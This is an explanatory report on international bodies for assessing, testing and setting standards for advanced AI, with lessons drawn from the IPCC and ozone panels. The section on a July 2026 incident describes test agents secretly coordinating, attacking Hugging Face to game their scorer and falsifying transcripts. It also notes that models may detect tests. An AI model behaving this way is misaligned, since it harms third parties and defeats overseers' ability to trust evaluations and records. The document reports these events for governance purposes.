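# International scientific review of advanced AI: how countries can assess, test and set standards together

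## What a multilateral review body for AI does, and what exists in late 2026

A multilateral review body for AI is an organisation through which several governments jointly examine what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry, and how developers should test and manage them. Governments began building such bodies after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. As of December 2026, the new efforts include a scientific panel at the United Nations, a separate series of expert reports that grew out of the summit, and a network of government institutes that test AI models. Older organisations, such as the international standards committees and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also work on AI.

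No single body does the whole job of assessing advanced AI, testing it and setting standards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes the panel, a UN body, as an "early-warning system", but the panel's experts have a mandate to read and weigh existing research, not to test models.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

In food safety, different people do each part of the job. For mercury in fish, toxicologists read the published studies of what mercury does to the body and write up what the studies show and how confident they are in those findings. A laboratory measures the mercury in a particular tin of tuna. A committee agrees on how laboratories should measure mercury and how much a tin may contain. An inspector visits the cannery to check whether it keeps to the limit.

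The AI equivalents have similar-sounding names. An *assessment* is a report in which experts weigh the published evidence on a question and say how sure they are. An *evaluation* is a test of a particular AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. A *standard* is an agreed written rule for how to measure, build or manage something. *Verification* means checking whether a company or state does what it has promised or is obliged to do.

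Official documents do not always distinguish between these terms. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as "systematic assessments" of a model or system, and uses "audit" for a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. When a communiqué promises an international "assessment", it could therefore mean that experts will review papers or that they will examine a model.

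What the body needs depends on its task. Experts can write an assessment without any company's permission, but they may have little information about a model released the week before. Evaluators need access to the model, engineers and computing power. People who write standards need agreement among those who will use them, which takes time. Verification requires an obligation to check against and a way to establish the facts, which trade secrets and states' reluctance to admit outsiders make difficult.

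Testing an AI model differs from testing tuna for mercury because the model may be able to tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Methods from older industries still help. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about its first short brief, panel member Qinghua Lu cites the incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Lu adds that these may not be enough as AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) grow more capable.

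### Frontier models and non-frontier states

Much of this work concerns the most capable models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) identified particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, which it defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, plus narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. Today, *frontier model* usually has a slightly narrower meaning, covering only the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. This excludes a specialised tool for designing proteins, even if the tool is dangerous.

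The words "at a given time" matter in a mandate because a founding document that lists particular models, or permanently fixes one level of ability, will soon describe systems that are no longer considered advanced. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents went in a single year from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes to reliably completing some that take about half an hour.

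A *non-frontier state* is a country where no developer of the most capable models is based. Nearly every country is one, including developed countries such as Australia and developing countries such as Kenya. UN rules instead classify states by development, for example by requiring one co-chair of the UN's panel to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Non-frontier states all have less direct access to evidence about the most capable models, because the unreleased models and the staff who know them best are subject to other governments' laws.

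### Three tests of a science panel

Scientists have advised groups of governments for decades, and some of their reports change policy while others have no visible effect. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) offers an explanation that people still use: the intended audience must find the information credible, relevant and legitimate. *Credibility* is whether users think the science is sound. *Relevance*, which the paper calls salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time to affect it. *Legitimacy* is whether those affected think the process was fair and took their concerns into account. The group's later journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise all three together.

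All three depend on the audience's judgement, and audiences differ. Few ministers can check a technical claim themselves, so they go by who took part, which organisation stands behind the report, and whether anyone seems to have steered it to serve their own interests. Doing well on two does not make up for failing the third. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review. Its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity treaty, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions it answered.

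A gain on one test can mean a loss on another because different audiences judge the same decision differently. If officials help to choose the questions, the report is more likely to tell a minister something useful, but a sceptical scientist is more likely to suspect political steering. If officials are excluded, the science looks more independent, but the experts may spend a year on something nobody has to decide. Widening the membership can make the process fairer but also pull the agenda away from what a particular audience needed. These trade-offs are not inevitable. Cash and colleagues point out that bringing scientists from developing countries into an assessment dominated by rich countries can help on every test, since the newcomers supply missing knowledge, ask questions that matter to more people and give their countries a stake in the result.

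Their study of a shrinking aquifer under the American Great Plains shows how people can manage the tension. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model, such as what would happen if they capped pumping. Federal scientists supplied the modelling and used peer review to protect its quality. A water-district manager and a county farm adviser carried messages between the two groups, and each answered to several parties. Several districts in Texas lacked those connections. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to restrict pumping but had no information that would convince the people they served.

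It is unclear how far this scheme carries over to AI. The original research covered water, climate forecasting, agriculture and fisheries. It claims that each test has a minimum level but does not specify that level, and it acknowledges finding no formula for balancing the tests. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, however, applies the scheme to another field, health advice, with "quality" in place of credibility. In AI, a handful of private companies hold much of the evidence, a difficulty that is hard to find in the original cases.

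The trade-off between scientific credibility and government involvement has already shaped the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a light guiding role and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might exert influence. The result favours credibility. The founding resolution gives governments no power to approve the panel's text, and the panel says that the UN does not review its findings either. United Nations University (2025) similarly argues that science stays more credible when the people who assess evidence do not also regulate. However, governments may find it easier to set aside a report they had no hand in.

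### From Bletchley to the General Assembly

Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union attended the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. In their declaration, they promised to work towards a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks. That promise led to the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report). The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

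On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union joined AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in backing collaboration on testing the next generation of models (UK government, 2023). China was not among them. Assessment and testing have had different memberships ever since. China has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel but no seat in the network of government testing bodies that formed in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). All of the Network's ten members except Kenya had joined the smaller group at Bletchley.

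The UN Secretary-General separately convened a temporary advisory body in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a standing scientific panel and a forum in which all countries could discuss AI. In September 2024, UN member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation.

Agreeing the details took another eleven months. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, without a vote, according to UN records. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add short briefs on particular subjects. Their work excludes military AI. The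 resolution also sets up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days at which the UN Panel presents its report. The UN Panel released its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### What exists in December 2026

The UN Panel and the Safety Report are the easiest pair to mix up, because both produce assessments and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to frontier risks, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN Panel's broader work. The two still overlap, since the UN Panel devoted its first brief to AI agents escaping human control, which is clearly a frontier risk.

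The Network deals with evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, credits its own AI centre with founding it, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The Network has dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name, which CADE describes as part of a longer-term shift towards rigorous, comparable measurement of capabilities and risks. Members run joint tests, and in July 2026 they completed their first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), making results comparable, and getting a model's best performance. This is close to standard-setting, but guidance from a group of institutes is not a formal standard.

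Formal standards come from older organizations. The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies take part in it. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, matches the four tasks least closely. It publishes principles for AI policy and keeps a repository of initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. One entry, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), covers the UN Panel. OECD research also contributed to the future scenarios in the 2026 Safety Report.

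| Body | Who created it | Which task it performs | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Assessment | Set or enforce rules, prescribe policy, cover military AI, or demand access to a model |
| Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Assessment of frontier risks | Recommend specific policies or bind anyone |
| The Network | Government bodies led by the United States, 2024 | Evaluation, with shared guidance on methods | Force a developer to submit a model or an evaluator to follow its guidance |
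| Formal standards committees (chiefly SC 42) | ISO and IEC, 2017 | Standard-setting | Make a standard compulsory or inspect those who adopt it |
| OECD | Its member governments, 1961 | Supports assessment through research and policy data | Test frontier models or enforce its AI principles |

None of the five bodies in the table performs verification. One reason is that there has been little to verify. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but Bengio and colleagues found that most such efforts remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into law. National regulators can check compliance with their own laws, but none of the five bodies can do so on behalf of other countries.

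The newer bodies also have weak institutional support. The Safety Report's mandate comes from a summit series that still relies on informal rules, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, administer the report. The UN Panel has a firmer legal basis but no dedicated budget. The resolution asks for secretariat support "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. It also allows the General Assembly to decide, during a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, whether the UN Panel's terms of reference should continue.

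## Deciding which tasks to give the body

Anyone designing an international AI body has to decide early whether one organisation should assess, test, write standards and verify compliance, or several should divide the work. Researchers drew up many of the options in 2023, before the UN Panel or the Network existed, so we can compare their designs with what governments later built.

### The models on offer

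Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions that might need an international home, from safety research to control over the chips and data that go into AI. They grouped these into four imagined organisations:

- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would gather experts to write assessments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
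- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets aviation standards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering.
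- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would buy or build advanced AI for societies that lack it, much as the public-private partnership Gavi does with vaccines.
- An *AI Safety Project* would pool researchers, computing power and access to models for technical safety work. It copies CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the fusion project ITER.

This scheme has no separate organisation for testing. Ho and colleagues put audits and evaluations under monitoring compliance, and research into evaluation methods under the Safety Project. The Network, which governments set up the following year, fits neither well, since its members test models together but don't monitor compliance.

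*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models. Five of these models cover the same functions as Ho and colleagues' four organisations.

| Model in the review | What it would do | Precedents | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish what experts know, without prescribing policy | IPCC and the UN's biodiversity and ozone panels | Commission on Frontier AI |
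| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states agree on a response and on informal norms | G7, G20, OECD, treaty conferences | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules, help states apply them, sometimes certify a country's regime | World Trade Organization, ICAO, Financial Action Task Force | Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stop dangerous uses or spread through inspections, licences and export controls | IAEA safeguards, Nuclear Suppliers Group | Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
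| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warn of emergencies and coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board, UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | None |
| International joint research | Pool money and talent for a shared project | CERN, ITER, Human Genome Project | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Bring the technology to those without it | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

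The two rows without a counterpart matter to anyone designing the body. Political agreement is a different job from scientific agreement, and the UN gave it to the Global Dialogue instead of the UN Panel. None of the five bodies described earlier is responsible for coordinating an emergency response.

An existing institution shows that a function is possible under the conditions in which that institution was built. CERN exists because none of its founding countries could pursue advanced nuclear physics alone, whereas several companies can already build frontier models without help from governments. The IAEA opened in 1957, but critics cited by Maas and Villalobos point out that it adopted its safeguards document in 1961 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records a further objection, that states have no agreement on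 AI's dangers comparable to their reaction to Hiroshima. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) reviews the IAEA, CERN, ICAO and the IPCC and concludes that none of them can be copied whole. That seems right, so designers should borrow functions one at a time.

### Why combine tasks, and why keep them apart

Combining tasks in one body makes better use of scarce experts. Hausenloy and Dennis estimated in 2023 that a few dozen leading experts were running model evaluations. Published research on the risks of advanced AI was also scarce, which is one reason to favor combining the Commission with the Safety Project, a pairing Ho and colleagues called obvious. A panel with its own laboratory could fill some gaps in the literature instead of only reporting them.

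Combining tasks could also help findings lead to action. Governments can ignore an assessment from a body with no powers, but an organisation that both identifies a danger and writes the rules has to explain itself if it does nothing.

The body could take on its tasks gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path in which national institutes begin with evaluations and build common structures for sharing data. Governments then work out safeguards at the AI summits, the new agency starts checking companies' conduct against those safeguards, and trial inspections of data centres come last. This order makes sense because inspectors need an agreed standard to check against.

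The case for separating tasks is mostly about incentives. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on organisational theory to argue that functions needing different standards of judgement should be separate but coordinated. Its example is scientific journals, which have traditionally decided both whether a finding is sound and whether it deserves attention. This has often made replications and negative results hard to publish.

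A panel that also regulated could face a similar conflict. Suppose it has set a capability threshold, meaning a level of measured ability that triggers an agreed response, and new evidence suggests that the threshold is too high. Its members, as scientists, should publish the evidence at once, but as regulators they would also have to consider the companies that complied in good faith and the governments that fought for that threshold. They might decide, without any dishonesty, that the evidence needed another year. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between experts and policymakers for much the same reason.

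No international AI body yet has the power both to issue scientific findings and to set rules, so the argument for separating the two still rests on incentives and on examples from other fields. It counts against having the same people approve both, but the two functions could still share laboratories, datasets and definitions.

Differences in speed also favour separating assessment from standard-setting. According to Hausenloy and Dennis, ICAO takes two years on average to adopt a proposed standard. An assessment that had to wait for such a slow process would describe models that people no longer used.

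### Carnegie's two tracks, and what governments built

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin School, argues that even the single task of assessment may be too much for one organisation. A broad report attracts more countries but gives them more to disagree about. Peer-reviewed sources are more rigorous, but companies hold the newest evidence. Involving governments in drafting wins political support but makes the process somewhat slower and less independent.

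They therefore proposed two reports. Governments and scientists would work together on the UN's report, which would cover a wide range of risks and benefits over a cycle of several years. Independent academics would write the other report at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. The two teams could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither should have to wait for the other before publishing.

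The UN Panel that governments created covers as broad a subject as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but differs from their proposal in that its experts write alone and report every year. According to Xinhua, its preliminary report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, governments appoint the members, and the co-chairs meet them to hear their views up to twice a year. The most similar body is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose drafts governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had considered that arrangement and thought it would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee does not cover economic benefits or safety standards.

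They also warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the treatment of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. The worry about dilution looks too pessimistic so far, because the UN Panel devoted its first brief to loss of human control.

The question of legitimacy is still open. The resolution asks the co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue to seek common understandings among governments, taking into account earlier Dialogue summaries and stakeholders' contributions, but it does not tell them to consider the UN Panel's annual report. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggests that the new co-chairs use the UN Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass", though they are free to decline.

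On the narrower track, the Safety Report has continued with independent editors, roughly as Pouget and colleagues hoped, but without the permanent host they wanted. They examined three possible hosts and found a flaw in each. The Network had few members and did not include China, the OECD looked like a club of rich countries, and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, often depended on project-by-project funding.

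The result is two expert-led assessments and none that governments help to write. Yoshua Bengio's leading role in both makes coordination easy, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them.

### One incident, four tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received tasks they could not complete in the intended way, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

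METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did the work closest to a tester's. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents did and "thought". Their access shaped what they could find. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen for signs of the intrusion, and later a much broader set that brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was one agent's name. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. Most of those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack.

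An international tester with access to the models could have rerun them under other conditions to see whether they would do something worse. METR could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. Institutes in several countries could also have checked whether the problem was limited to OpenAI. METR notes reports that other companies' agents have improvised similar message boards.

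A tester can establish what happened in July, but a minister also needs to know how much to infer from it. The UN Panel published its brief on 21 September, less than four weeks after METR's report. The brief considers the incident alongside wider research on agents that pursue unintended goals, and distinguishes what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems. It attributes the immediate failure to neglect of basic security, but treats the way developers train agents as the more serious concern. It does not predict a severe loss of control. This is an assessor's job, and the UN Panel could do it without entering OpenAI's offices, though it had no power to obtain a missing transcript.

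The body could set standards based on the episode. Countries have not yet agreed on an international rule, but the candidates are fairly clear. A standard could require developers to screen out impossible tasks, or at least to watch for their effects. The designers of the test estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. The standard could also specify how to isolate agents from one another and how to keep records where agents cannot alter them, since about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some falsified activity. It could also set out what an incident report must disclose. METR's own report opened with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and others could do the same.

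**The verifier.** METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the company's plans for repair, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. Together, these omissions come close to a list of what a verifier would do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether a developer's fixes address the causes, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, one reader called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that examines plane crashes, with a law to compel companies that refuse.

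However, compulsion could make companies less cooperative. About two weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI agreed to let the investigators in, and it then gave them more data than it had first offered. A company that expected a penalty might have shared less and taken longer. Even METR, which had no power to punish, worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. It acknowledges that this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. This is a good reason not to make a tester who relies on invitations responsible for verification as well. Testing and standard-setting are easier to combine, because the people who find a flaw in a test are well placed to say how to avoid it.

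### Choosing a mandate

The following order of questions should settle most cases.

1. **What decision is stuck, and who has to make it?** A minister who cannot tell which experts to believe needs an assessment. One who needs to know what a particular model can do needs an evaluation. If laboratories keep getting results that nobody can compare, the gap is a standard, and if companies have made promises that nobody checks, it is verification.
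2. **Does the task have what it depends on?** If a tester has no access to models, or a verifier has no obligation to check against, obtaining it is the body's first job.
3. **Does another body already do this?** If so, strengthening that body may be quicker than founding a rival. A second assessment is worth having if it differs in speed, scope or authorship.
4. **Would an honest result in one task damage the body's position in another?** If it might cost the body access, money or members, give the tasks to separate organisations. Failing that, give them to separate teams and let each publish without the other's consent.
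5. **Who has to respond to the findings?** Name that person or forum in the founding document and set a deadline. Separate bodies need this most.
6. **When may the body take on more?** Set a review date and a condition, such as two years of reliable joint testing before any inspections begin.

A mandate is probably too wide if reports arrive after ministers have decided, or if members spend their meetings arguing about which subjects to include. It is a worse sign if draft findings become milder as a vote on new rules approaches, or if companies volunteer less information once the body gains the power to penalise them.

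If the mandate is too narrow, the body's reports will tend to leave out the question readers care about most, as METR's report did when it treated OpenAI's safeguards as out of scope. Governments may also praise each report without anyone having to respond to it, or start paying someone else to study the questions the body must exclude.

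## What the climate, ozone, biodiversity and cancer panels show

Most proposals for an AI panel start from the IPCC, which governments set up in 1988 to tell them what scientists know about climate change. Other panels connect experts to governments in different ways, some of which suit AI better. The ozone panels report to the members of a treaty, who can tighten its limits quickly. The biodiversity panel uses knowledge that never appears in journals, and the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO) usually judges one substance at a time.

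### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC relies on volunteer authors to review existing research and does none of its own. In each cycle, they write three volumes, on the physical science of climate change, on its impacts and on ways to limit it, followed by a shorter synthesis. Each volume has a summary for policymakers, which is the part most people read. The last two cycles took about six and a half years each, according to Climate Analytics (2025).

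An IPCC report starts with an outline. Under IPCC procedures (2013), governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected scientific leaders nominate people for a scoping meeting, which drafts the chapter plan. Government delegates then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, timetable and budget. The IPCC records that more than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo in March 2009 to plan a special report on extreme events and disasters, and that governments agreed to commission it a month later. This step gives governments a good deal of influence, because a question missing from the outline is unlikely to get a chapter.

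The scientific leaders of each IPCC working group (the team responsible for one volume) choose the authors from lists of nominees, but may also pick people who weren't nominated. Under the rules, the authors should represent a range of scientific views, regions and levels of experience. According to the IPCC, 63% of the people who wrote the latest physical science volume were new to the process. Governments therefore have less control over who writes the reports than they do at the UN Panel, where the General Assembly appoints the members.

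Experts normally have eight weeks to review the first draft of an IPCC report. Experts and governments then have at least another eight weeks to review a second draft, after which governments comment again on the summary alone. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot also be its authors, to check that the authors deal properly with the comments. After publication, the IPCC posts the drafts, comments and authors' replies online. According to an IPCC chart, 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments reviewed the physical science volume. They made about 333 comments for every author.

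The table gives the scale of the sixth cycle, which ended in 2023. The figures for the impacts volume come from SweDev, a network of Swedish development researchers, and NF-POGO Alumni, a network of ocean scientists. Those for the mitigation volume come from the UNFCCC, the UN climate treaty body.

| Volume | Authors | Publications reviewed | Review comments | Approval of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
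| Physical science | 234 | 14,000 | 78,007 | August 2021 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 270 | over 34,000 | 62,418 | February 2022 |
| Mitigation (limiting climate change) | 278 | over 18,000 | over 59,000 | April 2022 |

The workload of IPCC authors keeps growing. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), the climate literature grew by more than 500% and the number of review comments by more than 260% between the fourth and sixth assessment cycles, while author teams grew far less.

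IPCC reports use standard terms so that readers can tell a firm finding from a tentative one. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high, depending on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Where a probability can be estimated, the reports use a *likelihood* scale instead. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. These terms let readers follow a finding from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that humans had caused most of the recent warming, in 2007 very likely, and in 2013 extremely likely. In 2021 it judged it unequivocal that humans had warmed the planet, and gave no probability.

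Governments "accept" the full volume, which means that they consider it balanced but have not gone through it sentence by sentence. They must approve the summary line by line, in a meeting with the authors that lasts about two weeks. Any government can object to a sentence, and the authors then suggest wording that everyone might accept. The summary must stay consistent with the chapters, though the authors sometimes have to adjust a chapter to match the approved summary, and must then list the changes in writing. These meetings tend to overrun. The IPCC (2022) expected to finish approving the mitigation summary on 1 April that year, but governments needed until 4 April.

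All this checking can still miss a serious mistake. The 2007 impacts volume claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong and came from a report that no journal had reviewed. The claim was in a chapter, not the summary, so delegates never checked it line by line. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* links the mistake to later reforms of IPCC procedure, and the panel now has a protocol for investigating and correcting errors. An AI panel needs such a protocol even more, because so much AI research appears without peer review.

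### What government approval does to the findings

Critics say that line-by-line approval lets governments water down the science. The most detailed test of this is by Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They compared the drafts that governments received with the final texts of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth cycles. All eight final texts were longer, by 17% to 53%.

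For one of them, the 2014 summary on impacts, they also traced all 886 changes and coded their purposes. The authors made 598 of these before the meeting, while responding to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came from the meeting. The earlier changes were mostly about clarity, scientific rigour and explanation, while those from the meeting put more emphasis on policy relevance and fuller examples. Changes to how far a statement was qualified made up only about 6% of the purposes in the meeting, against 5% before it, whereas one would expect a lot of added hedging if governments were mainly there to weaken claims.

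A longer summary could still be weaker, and the cuts are more worrying. The section on international cooperation in the 2014 mitigation summary shrank from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions for countries grouped by region or income. That year's synthesis summary lost a box on the climate treaty's central goal.

The study has some weaknesses. Its co-author Chris Field had, according to Carnegie Science, co-chaired the IPCC's second working group, which wrote the summary the team coded. The team also had to judge the purpose of each change, and it had no similar report produced without government approval to compare with the eight summaries.

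One controversial finding that survived was the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. It implies that somebody has to stop emitting. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions at the approval meeting in September 2013. It was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The authors had expected resistance because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared the chapter with it in mind. Mach and colleagues found that the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

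In 2023 Finland wanted the synthesis summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. *Governmental approval*, a study of how approval sessions work, argues that governments may sometimes make the reports irrelevant to policy, although approval is meant to make them relevant.

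Government approval seems to do little damage to most of the science. The passages at risk are those that group countries or bear on an ongoing negotiation. In an AI report, these would probably be the comparisons of American and Chinese developers' safety practices, which many governments would most want to read.

The main argument for approval is that a government can't easily disown a text that it agreed to sentence by sentence. This is plausible, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the next reports notes that the IPCC's fifth assessment cycle is credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. But much of the testimony about governments' "ownership" of the text comes from people who ran the IPCC, and *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* notes that researchers know surprisingly little about how well legislators understand the summaries' main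 messages. Approval also didn't keep the United States in the IPCC or the biodiversity panel. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered withdrawal from both (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026).

Line-by-line approval adds little delay, taking two weeks of a cycle of six and a half years. Governments' control over the timetable has done more harm. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that by October 2026 governments had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the next three volumes should appear. Many countries want all three in time for the end of 2028, when governments finish a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want some of the work to come out later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026)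 sets out the argument that the faster schedule would give authors less than three years and would politicise the science by fitting it to the review.

Earlier timetables were usually a formality, according to one delegation cited in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. This dispute became linked to one over money, and in October governments also failed to agree on a budget. On 4 December they agreed on the budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair had warned that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided on the timetable before the end of 2026. If that was right, the volumes can no longer all appear by then.

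When decisions require consensus, a few governments can delay the work regardless of their views on the science. Voting would avoid this. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested letting a council of 40 states amend the AI panel's annual report by a two-thirds majority and letting states in the minority add dissenting footnotes. The General Assembly did not adopt this proposal.

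### The ozone panels and a treaty that could change

The ozone panels have had a more direct effect on rules than the IPCC, even though governments don't approve their reports line by line. They work for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Article 6 requires members to review the treaty's controls at least every four years, using new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The expert panels report in time for each review. One covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and a third technology and costs.

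The reports matter because the members can act on them quickly. To tighten the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers, they try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The new limit binds every member about six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. (Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.)

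This procedure worked well the first time it was used. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main cause of ozone depletion, by the end of the 1990s. In 1989 the scientific panel concluded that this was far too little, because atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the next century even if every country complied. The technology experts reported that industry could replace nearly all CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Between 1990 and 2007 they adjusted the treaty's controls six times.

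It helped that scientists could put the damage from different chemicals on one scale. A chemical's *ozone-depletion potential* is the ozone loss that a kilogram of it causes, divided by the loss that a kilogram of CFC-11 causes. The treaty limits a weighted total for each group of chemicals:

total = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depletion potential)

Under the Montreal Protocol, CFC-115 has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.6, so ten tonnes of it count as six. This weighting meant a company could switch between chemicals without negotiators having to reopen the treaty.

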